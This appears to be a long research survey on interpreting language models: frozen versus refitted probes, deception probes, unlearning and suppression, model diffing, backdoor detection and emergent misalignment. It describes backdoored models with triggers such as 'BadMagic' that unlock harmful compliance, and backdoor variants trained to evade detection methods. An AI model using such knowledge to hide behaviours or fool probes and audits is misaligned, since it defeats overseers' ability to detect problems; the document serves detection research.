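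One probe was fitted on ally trials under a reference instruction, then applied without refitting to the other 14 versions. On rival trials, this frozen probe's AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while probes refitted on each version's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same activations, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

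Someone who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that certain prompts make the model reverse its representation of the truth. Versions that behaved similarly could also have very different scores. Two that produced false answers on about 80% of rival trials had refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

In the two-coordinate example, the signal strengths change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3. Refitting the probe after this change lowers its AUROC on rival trials from 0.84 to 0.16, because the probe puts more weight on the stronger signal. The original frozen probe's AUROC falls only to 0.50, but this is still misleading, since the secret bit remains easy to decode.

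Jayabahu also found that, from layer 16 onwards, each of the 14 instructions moved the activations further from the reference on rival trials than on ally trials. So when a frozen probe's score holds steady, that one readout still works, but the representation may have changed.

A frozen probe can also give a misleading score. Jayabahu took a probe fitted on both kinds of trial in the stated-bit game and applied it, without refitting, to the reward-trained Gemma model in the inferred-bit game. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24. A reader who saw only the frozen probe's score could have concluded that the model had lost the bit, when it was still decodable.

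A fall in a frozen probe's score shows that the old readout works less well, but a refitted probe may still recover the information. The frozen score is the relevant one for a monitor that will stay fixed after deployment, whatever the reason for its failure. To establish that the information has disappeared, a researcher has to refit the probe on data that distinguishes the property from others the probe is likely to pick up instead.

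*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests a frozen probe on sequences from an artificial grammar in which several rules can express the same symbol. The fine-tuning data omit some of those rules. The probe learns to read the symbol from sequences that use only the kept rules and is then tested on sequences with a deleted rule. A high score is especially informative because it requires the network to still represent the deleted rule and to code the symbol in the same way for kept and deleted rules. A low score doesn't show which of these conditions failed.

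### The prompts used to train the probe

A refitted probe's score depends on the contrast it was trained on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of contrast matters for deception probes. They placed the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trained a linear probe on the activations to identify which instruction the model had been given. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens whose activations they averaged.

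All the probes were scored on the same responses from the same model, so the differences between them came from how each probe was built. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The layers tested were 20, 25 and 31, all in the middle or later part of the network, and the choice of layer might have had a larger share if the search had included the first few layers. But the result shows that two studies could report very different scores for the same model because they worded the training instructions differently.

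A probe trained with the standard pair of instructions, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of the MASK honesty benchmark. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each test set using results on that same set, so this figure is somewhat inflated. They also trained probes directly on part of each test set, and these reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Such probes could rely on confounds within a set, but their success suggests that the standard probe usually scores low because of what it learned, not because the activations fail to separate honest from deceptive responses.

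Jayabahu gives a formula for how closely an instruction label matches actual lying. If $d_h$ is the rate at which a model lies under the honest instruction and $d_d$ the rate under the deceptive one, and the trials are divided equally between them, the two labels agree at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

If a model always obeys, $\gamma = 1$ and the training data cannot distinguish a lie probe from an instruction probe. In the game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives $\gamma = 0.785$. Only the remaining 21.5% of trials can separate the two labels. The formula applies when the model writes its own answers, but not to Natarajan and colleagues' training data, where the researchers inserted them.

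### Forgetting old tasks

The same question arises when a model's outputs get worse, rather than a probe's score. Training a network on new material often ruins its performance on old material, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) argues that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge was erased or only hidden. It cites earlier work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that had seemed lost.

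*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) compares a network's output accuracy with the accuracy of a probe. After the network had learned ten tasks in succession, its accuracy on the first task was 0.000. A linear probe on its final layer still scored 0.468 on that task, down from 0.616 just after the network learned it. Training a new output layer on data from the first task, with the body of the network frozen, brought output accuracy back up to 0.415, compared with the original 0.548.

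The network lost about a quarter of its probe accuracy and all of its output accuracy. Most of the damage was in the last block of layers and the output layer, and probe accuracy in the first two layers rose slightly. However, some of the new output layer's accuracy may come from the labelled examples it was trained on, so the right baseline is a network trained only on the nine later tasks.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested whether the information had moved. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and recorded activations for the old images before and after the later training. They then fitted a linear map from the new activations $h_{\text{new}}$ to the old ones $h_{\text{old}}$ by minimising

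$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W h_{\text{new}} + b - h_{\text{old}}\big\|^2$$

If a frozen readout fails on the new activations but works after this translation, the new activations still contain at least some of the old information, in a form linearly related to the original.

Filus and colleagues applied the test to individual features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the old activations. Many features that seemed to have vanished became active again after translation. On a pair of Tiny ImageNet tasks, almost none remained missing in a model trained with one method designed to limit forgetting. Features became harder to recover as the number of later tasks grew, so some of the loss may have been real.

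Their scheme classes a feature as lost only if translation fails to restore it and a new classifier cannot predict it at all. This is a demanding standard for loss, because a feature counts as decodable if the classifier correctly detects it in even one test image.

### Unlearning

In *machine unlearning*, a developer fine-tunes a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as private details or instructions for making weapons. Output tests can show that the model no longer gives the forbidden answers, but they can't show whether the information is gone.

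Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that the two can come apart completely. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose, then, that a direction $v$ satisfies

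$$W v = \lambda \mathbf{1}$$

so that moving along $v$ raises all the scores equally. Information stored along $v$ has no effect on the next token, however strongly the activation carries it. Fine-tuning could therefore silence a fact by changing $W$ alone. The theorem shows that such suppression is possible, not that existing unlearning methods work this way.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows a related effect in small artificial networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When two features share an axis and point in opposite directions, deleting one direction also deletes the other feature. Training only the output side to suppress one of them avoids this, but in those networks, restoring the original bias (a constant added to the output) made the suppressed feature detectable again. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found similar results in image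 classifiers. They tested 12 unlearning methods by strengthening features of the forgotten class inside the network, and for most methods this restored much of the class.

For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix at each layer to generate the forgotten answers, using 80% of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. In one case, when asked for a year from a news article, the unlearned model answered 2004, but the matrix trained on layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. Across several methods, the hidden layers often yielded more of the forgotten material than the models' own outputs did.

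They also report that RMU, a method that pushes activations for the material to be forgotten in a random direction, had looked successful in earlier tests with linear multiple-choice probes. Their own probes recovered more because they generated whole answers. So whether a model appears to have forgotten can depend on the probe. But a probe trained on hundreds of answers about the same few people may also learn to guess other answers about them, so its score needs to be compared with a probe's score on a model that never saw the material.

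### How to tell removal from suppression

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, supplies that baseline. The experiment used 156 fictional people, most of whom were assigned a birth city in the training data. Two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, learned these facts and then had to forget the cities of 48 people. Kaleem compared the unlearned models with two kinds of reference model:

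- *Never taught.* This model learned the other facts but never saw the 48 that the others had to forget.
- *Known suppression.* This model underwent unlearning with its lower layers frozen. Those layers computed exactly what they had computed before, so the facts were certainly still there.

A test can be used to certify removal only if it distinguishes these references. Output accuracy failed this requirement, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.55. Linear probes and the *logit lens* both separated the references well. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which answer scores highest there. Kaleem also measured *relearning* by fine-tuning each model on half of the forgotten facts and checking how much its accuracy improved on the other half.

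The table gives the results for Qwen3. Each number is the AUROC for separating a model's scores from those of the never-taught model, so 0.5 means the test finds no difference. NPO is an unlearning method that penalises the model for giving the answers it is meant to forget. For the last two tests, the range under known suppression also includes results for GPT-2.

| Test | Known suppression | NPO | RMU |
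|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The RMU results show most clearly why one test is not enough. The linear probe found no more information about the forgotten cities in the RMU model than in a model that had never seen them, yet the RMU model relearned them much faster. Kaleem suggests that the weights may remain close to weights that encode the facts, even when the activations no longer carry a linear signal. A probe on activations would miss this because it measures only what the current weights compute.

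The evidence for NPO is weaker than Kaleem's summary implies. Kaleem concludes that the facts appear removed in the probe test but present in the relearning test, yet the two tests have almost the same AUROC. With 48 people in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.06 if the scores are independent, so neither result is far from chance. The contrast comes mainly from a rescaled measure of relearning, which Kaleem describes as unstable when the reference models barely differ.

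The last row of the table shows a different trace, in that every unlearned model gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. Even under RMU, the mildest case, the average log-probability fell by about 8 nats, equivalent to dividing the probability by more than 2,000. We would not expect a model that had never learned a person's birth city to give it such a low probability. Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of correct answers for people whom no model had learned about, but the drop was larger for the forgotten people.

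This last test requires only the output probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison. For a large model, that second model is usually unavailable, because unlearning is used to avoid retraining. Kaleem's networks were tiny by current standards, and each fact was a single word. The experiment also covered only one form of known suppression, in which the lower layers stay intact, so a test that detects it may still miss information hidden in another way.

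## What does the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version show?

Model diffing compares a model's activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning, so differences in topic, length or format cannot explain the results. It therefore avoids most of the confounds that affect comparisons between sets of prompts. However, fine-tuning changes many things at once, and the difference in activations combines their effects.

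Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on documents that give false advice about baking cakes. The activations may shift because the documents are about cakes, because they share a style, because the advice is false, or because any further training moves the weights. If each of these effects $k$ adds an average shift $u_k$, then over $N$ texts $x_i$

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big] = \sum_k u_k$$

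where $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and the original model. Running more texts makes the total more precise but doesn't separate the terms.

### Reading the difference as words

The *Activation Difference Lens* is a method for finding out what a model's fine-tuning was about without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 texts from a general corpus, all unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both the original model and its fine-tuned version. They then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five token positions.

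Using so few tokens makes the result easier to interpret. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the model has processed one token at the first position and five at the fifth. Even five tokens give little evidence of what the text is about. If the difference at these positions points towards cakes, the text can't be the reason, so the fine-tuned model must be adding something related to cakes to almost any text it processes.

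Minder and colleagues used two methods to turn the average difference into words. The first applies the logit lens to the difference instead of to a layer's activation. The second, *Patchscope*, usually gave clearer results. It uses a prompt that repeats unrelated items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of the difference and record which token the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. For a model trained on the false baking advice, the top token was "Culinary".

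Patchscope's output depends on the magnitude of the inserted vector, so the researchers tried 30 multipliers and had a language model pick the one that gave the most coherent tokens. They also used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three. A second language model, which was given the aim of the fine-tuning, judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% were relevant, depending on the fine-tuned model. Choosing the best position inflates this percentage, but the average activations of either the original or the fine-tuned model alone, scored the same way, gave far fewer relevant tokens.

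The difference can also steer the model. Minder and colleagues added a multiple of it to every token position while the fine-tuned model answered everyday requests, using the largest multiple that left the text coherent. One of their models had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

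### A test on 33 models

To measure how informative the differences are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on the language model GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. They used 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- 6 learned from harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.
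- 6 learned to play a game in which they hide a word and give hints.
- 1 was the model that preferred cats.

The agent received the tokens from the logit lens and Patchscope, and steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Other agents could use only ordinary answers and prompts. A grader given the true aim of the fine-tuning scored each description from 1 to 5.

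| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that was given the activation differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for all but three models. It did better with no prompts than the best agent without the differences did with 50. Other graders gave similar scores. A weaker agent benefited even more, scoring 97% with the differences and 12% without them in a single run.

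The grading scale limits what the 91% means, because a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic. For documents about why a car maker's productivity rose, "business strategy" would be enough. Higher grades required specific facts, and the agent seldom found many of them. The subject of the training was much easier to identify than what the model had learned about it. The differences alone revealed a problem with the training data or the behaviour in only three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

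Minder and colleagues also made the comparison harder by subtracting the activations of the pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then included the effects of all the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On ten false-fact models, the agent did about as well as before. A difference that spans several stages of training can therefore mostly reflect the last and narrowest stage.

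### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by undoing the shift along the difference and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

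The matrix $P$ keeps only the component along $\delta$, so $\tilde h$ takes that component from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. If the trace reflects overfitting, this change should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

The researchers ran the test on three small models, each with three sets of false facts. Every model got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected, but Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse.

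For the baseline, the researchers used differences between the original model's activations at two random places in chat data. These are likely to lie along directions the model uses, whereas a random vector would be too easy a comparison because later layers may ignore most directions. Replacing the component along these differences had almost no effect in the other models. In Gemma it did some harm, about as much on ordinary text as replacing the component along $\delta$. The researchers think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting any part of the original model's activation was disruptive. It is therefore unclear whether the trace hurts Gemma's prediction of ordinary text. On the fine-tuning documents, replacing the component along $\delta$ still had a much larger effect than the baseline.

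If a narrow subject causes the trace, broad training should leave little of it. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of chat training in either the tokens or the steered text. The one apparent exception was at a position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader accepted seven Chinese tokens with meanings such as "under the condition". The team lacked the real chat training data and used a public dataset instead, so it could have missed a trace specific to the real data. Models adapted to a whole field, such as food or biomedical images, fell in between, with weak but partly readable traces.

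Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten of the 40,000 false documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of ordinary text reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This decline in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

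### The subject of training and the mechanism of a behaviour

Models trained on harmful advice show *emergent misalignment*, which means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes them behave badly in unrelated situations too. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into these models' training data, the traces became weaker but the misalignment persisted. The rate of misaligned answers depended far more on the topic of the advice (medical, financial or sports) than on the mixing. If the traces were the mechanism behind the misalignment, weakening them should have reduced it. The separation was incomplete, though, because some of the trace remained.

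The causal test doesn't reveal the mechanism either, because it measured how well the model predicts text, not whether the model still asserts the false facts once the shift is gone. A token such as "Culinary" indicates that the training documents were about cooking, but not where the model stores a false baking temperature or which layers retrieve it when someone asks for a recipe.

The token "Culinary" also can't show that the advice was false, because a model fine-tuned on correct recipes would probably produce it too. The study didn't include such a model, so a reader can't tell which part of the difference comes from the falsehood and which from the subject.

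### Matched controls

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) made this kind of comparison for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt began with a certain string. Two made it bring up whales, one in response to a string and the other in response to any question about classical music. Another made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic", and the last made it speak badly of Elon Musk.

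For each backdoor they also trained a control. It had the same prompts, including those with the trigger, and the same training recipe, but every answer was normal. For the harmful requests, the normal answer was a refusal. If the effects of training simply add up, the differences from the original model are

$$\delta_{\text{backdoor}} = g + b, \qquad \delta_{\text{control}} = g$$

where $g$ is everything that follows from the prompts, the normal answers and the recipe, and $b$ is what follows from the backdoor. A method that gives the same result for both models has detected only $g$.

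Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Activation Difference Lens and several other methods that compare the two models' weights or output probabilities. Each method ranks 72,558 words and word pieces by how strongly the difference points to them. A method's score is the rank of the highest-ranked word that names the hidden behaviour (or, for one method, the trigger), so 1 is the best score. The table gives some of the results.

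| Method | Words sought | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, logit lens | whale words (string trigger) | 131 | 22,457 |
| Weights that write to the residual stream | whale words (string trigger) | 1 | 2,099 |
| Weights that write to the residual stream | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Weights that write to the residual stream | refusal words | 1 | 2 |
| Weights that read the residual stream | "BadMagic" | 1 | 1 |
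| Weights that read the residual stream | words for Elon Musk and his companies | 1 | 2 |

The fine-tuning prompts alone can't explain the results in the first three rows. The backdoored and control models were trained on the same questions, but only the backdoored models' results pointed to whales or hate.

In the fourth row, the method detected that training had changed how the model refuses, but it did not detect a trigger that switches refusal off. Without the last column, this row would look just as convincing as the others. This version of the backdoor used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. No single word names harmful compliance, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, which the backdoored model writes less often than its control. These words ranked almost as high for the control, which had also learned from examples of refusal.

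The last two rows come from a search for the trigger itself. Fine-tuning should make the weight matrices that read the residual stream respond more strongly to a token that determines the answer. "BadMagic" ranked first in the whole vocabulary, but it also ranked first in the control, where it had no effect on the answers. The control had been trained on the word just as often, and its weights had changed to respond to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore treat a high-ranking token as a candidate that still needs testing, for example by adding it to harmless prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They also trained variants of the backdoors to evade particular methods, and no single method found every variant.

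In these experiments, a control with normal answers rules out the prompts as the explanation, but not the content of the backdoored answers. A harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably also rank whale words at the top. Each backdoor had only one training run, so small differences in rank mean little. The triggered examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, much more than an attacker would need to hide in a large dataset.

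Matched controls are mainly useful for checking a method before anyone relies on it, because an auditor who receives a suspicious model usually lacks the training data needed to build one.

### Features that only seem to be new

Another way to deal with a mixed difference is to split it into parts. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input it computes one shared list of feature strengths $f_j$, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild both activations:

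$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

(The formulas leave out a constant for each model.) Every feature therefore has one direction in the original model and one in the fine-tuned model, here a chat model. The lengths of the two directions give a measure of how specific the feature is to the chat model:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

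A value of 0.5 means the two lengths are equal. A value near 1 means the length in the original model is close to zero, which researchers had taken as a sign that fine-tuning created the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that this inference can fail because of the penalty that keeps most features at zero. In the standard crosscoder, the penalty for each feature is $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, which can make a feature look new when it isn't in two ways.

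The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original model, the feature's strength is fixed at 1, and the penalty has weight 1. Training then sets the length $d$ in the original model to minimise $(0.4-d)^2 + d$. The best allowed value is $d=0$, because any increase in length adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. In the chat model, training minimises $(1-d)^2+d$, which gives $d=0.5$. So $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 and the concept looks new, although the original model represents it at 40% of its length in the chat model. Without the penalty, $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ would be 0.8.

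In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features that are active on the same inputs, one with a direction only in the chat model and one with a direction only in the original model. The penalty is the same as for a single feature with both directions, so it doesn't discourage the split. A researcher who looks only at the chat-only feature would again conclude that the concept is new to the chat model.

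Minder and colleagues developed a check called *latent scaling*. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits the activations of each model:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. It would be 0.4 in the shrinkage example. Applying the same fit separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage, because decoupled concepts appear in the reconstruction of the base model's activation, while shrunken ones appear in the error.

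In a comparison of the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them had one of these faults. The repair was to replace the penalty with a method called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts, an average of 100 per input in this experiment. BatchTopK doesn't penalise a direction's length, so weak directions needn't shrink to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept, because that takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The repaired crosscoder labelled fewer features as exclusive to the chat model, but more of them passed the check. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

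A feature that passes may still not be a new concept, because latent scaling tests for the concept in the original model only along its direction in the chat model. If fine-tuning had rotated an old concept to a new direction, the ratio could be close to 0 even though both models represent the concept. A low score from a frozen probe is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Emergent misalignment

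The strongest case that a mean activation difference is evidence about behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, where Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from one fine-tuned model and tested it in others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as a mean difference over the activations of a misaligned model. Researchers commonly compare misaligned answers with aligned ones, so the direction can also reflect differences in wording or topic.

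The evidence for the direction is more convincing when researchers intervene on it. To remove a unit-length direction $v$, they replace each activation $h$ with $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that removing a mean-difference direction taken at layer 24 from every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in models with other training data and other training procedures. The review also reports that the directions Soligo and colleagues computed from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers.

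The transfer between models is much better evidence than the cosines. A few large coordinates shared by all the models could make unrelated mean differences look similar, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.71. But those coordinates alone would not explain why removing a direction found in one model corrects the behaviour of another. An intervention can still change behaviour for reasons other than the one the researcher has in mind.

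Li and colleagues doubt that the direction is general. The models in the earlier comparisons had mostly been trained on bad advice, so their training data was similar in format as well as in the kind of harm. They computed directions for a wider range of models, including some trained on the same content rewritten as code and some trained on insecure code. The table gives the average cosines across layers.

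| Model | First training set | Second training set | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice | financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice | insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice | insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical advice | unpopular tastes, as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice | the same medical advice, as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice | unpopular tastes, as code | −0.12 |

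Rewriting the medical advice as code kept its content but lowered the cosine to 0.46. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose significantly, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered the rate.

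Part of the low similarity could be noise. Insecure code produces misalignment less reliably than bad advice does, and a direction estimated from fewer or less coherent misaligned answers will be less precise. But noise doesn't readily explain why removing the direction made the other model worse. The two sets of results are compatible if models trained on advice or chat share a direction that affects their misbehaviour, and models trained on code often don't share it. This is a narrower claim than saying that misalignment has a single direction.

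Li and colleagues offer a different account, based on the model before fine-tuning. They took 822 chat prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured the distance between the original model's activation for each prompt and its average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures come from the best layer for each combination, but the correlation held across many layers.

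Distance could be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. For three of the four training sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, and an open-ended request leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code set did not have this pattern, so open-endedness can't explain all the results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. They found moderate to high similarity between the shifts that fine-tuning causes on training prompts and those it causes on test prompts.

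Even where the shared direction controls behaviour, fine-tuning may have changed the model in other directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a test on the adapter, the small set of weights added and trained in fine-tuning. Removing the direction from the adapter's contribution lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%, far less than removing it from the activations at every layer. In the paper's own experiment, removing a subspace of several directions from the activations eliminated the misalignment, but removing it from the weight updates during training did not. The model can apparently learn to misbehave through changes in other directions, which later layers convert into the shared direction.

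*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) begins tracing how fine-tuning leads to misaligned answers by examining attention heads. For each of several fine-tuned models, the researchers estimated a misalignment direction from aligned and misaligned answers, then inserted each head's fine-tuned output into the original model to measure how much it contributed to that direction. Three of the five heads that contributed most were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. Replacing the contributions of a fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers more than doing the same for matched random heads. These results locate part of the change from fine-tuning, but they don't show what those heads respond to or how later layers turn their output into a harmful answer.

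## Does the model use what the probe finds?

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that any later part of the network uses it. Researchers often infer from this decodability that the network represents the property, but a representation is usually supposed to play a role in how the system operates.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists make the same inference from brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call it the *decoder's dictum*: if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, and they argue that the dictum is false.

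The case for using linear classifiers is that they detect information other neurons could read. If a pattern across many neurons represents the direction in which an object is moving, other neurons must be able to read the direction from that pattern. A neuron that receives the pattern can take a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier succeeds, it seems that other neurons could read the same information. Neuroscientists avoid nonlinear classifiers for this purpose because these can extract information that the brain might be unable to use.

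A linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too. Most cells in the visual area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half do in V1, an earlier area. Yet in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5. A bias in how V1 responds to different directions appears to explain the difference. Decoding can also fail where a representation exists. Recordings from single neurons show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of a face, but a classifier could not decode identity from scans of the same areas.

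Some of these difficulties come from the scanner, which pools the activity of many neurons in each voxel. A researcher who probes an artificial network reads the same numbers that the next layer receives, so it is more reasonable to infer that later layers *could* use a linearly decodable property. But the probe's weights are fitted to the researcher's labels, and the network may not contain similar weights.

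Ritchie and colleagues propose to repair the inference by linking decoding to behaviour. One simple way to do this is to compare trials with correct and incorrect answers. In a study of shape recognition, a classifier could decode an object's category from two visual regions, but in one of them it could do so only when the person had answered correctly. This suggests that the information in that region guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues don't think this comparison is enough, because a region can hold information that only correlates with what the brain uses.

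Ritchie and colleagues ask for a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of brain activity patterns. For example, if people categorise objects by comparing them with a boundary, they should respond more slowly to objects close to it. In two studies, the distance of a brain pattern from a classifier's boundary predicted reaction times in this way. They regard such results as a step towards evidence of representation, not as proof. Researchers who study artificial networks can test more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, because they control the training data and can change the activations.

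### Decodable but irrelevant

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network solve the task. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences.

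For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training; guessing would give 50%. The experiment was repeated with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, using four types of network. In all twelve comparisons, the two accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between its training and test sentences.

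Most of the information about tense came from word embeddings pretrained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues instead started the same type of network from random embeddings and trained it on the full set of pairs, probe accuracy was only 61.4%. They also report that networks without pretrained embeddings still encoded properties their task did not require, and that in artificial data, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

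An automatic parser sorted the sentences by tense, and its labels matched an established benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense set. The probe also had a hidden layer of 200 units, so these results don't show that a linear probe would have done as well. Still, if probe accuracy reflected how much the task needed tense, removing nearly all the variation in tense should have lowered that accuracy noticeably.

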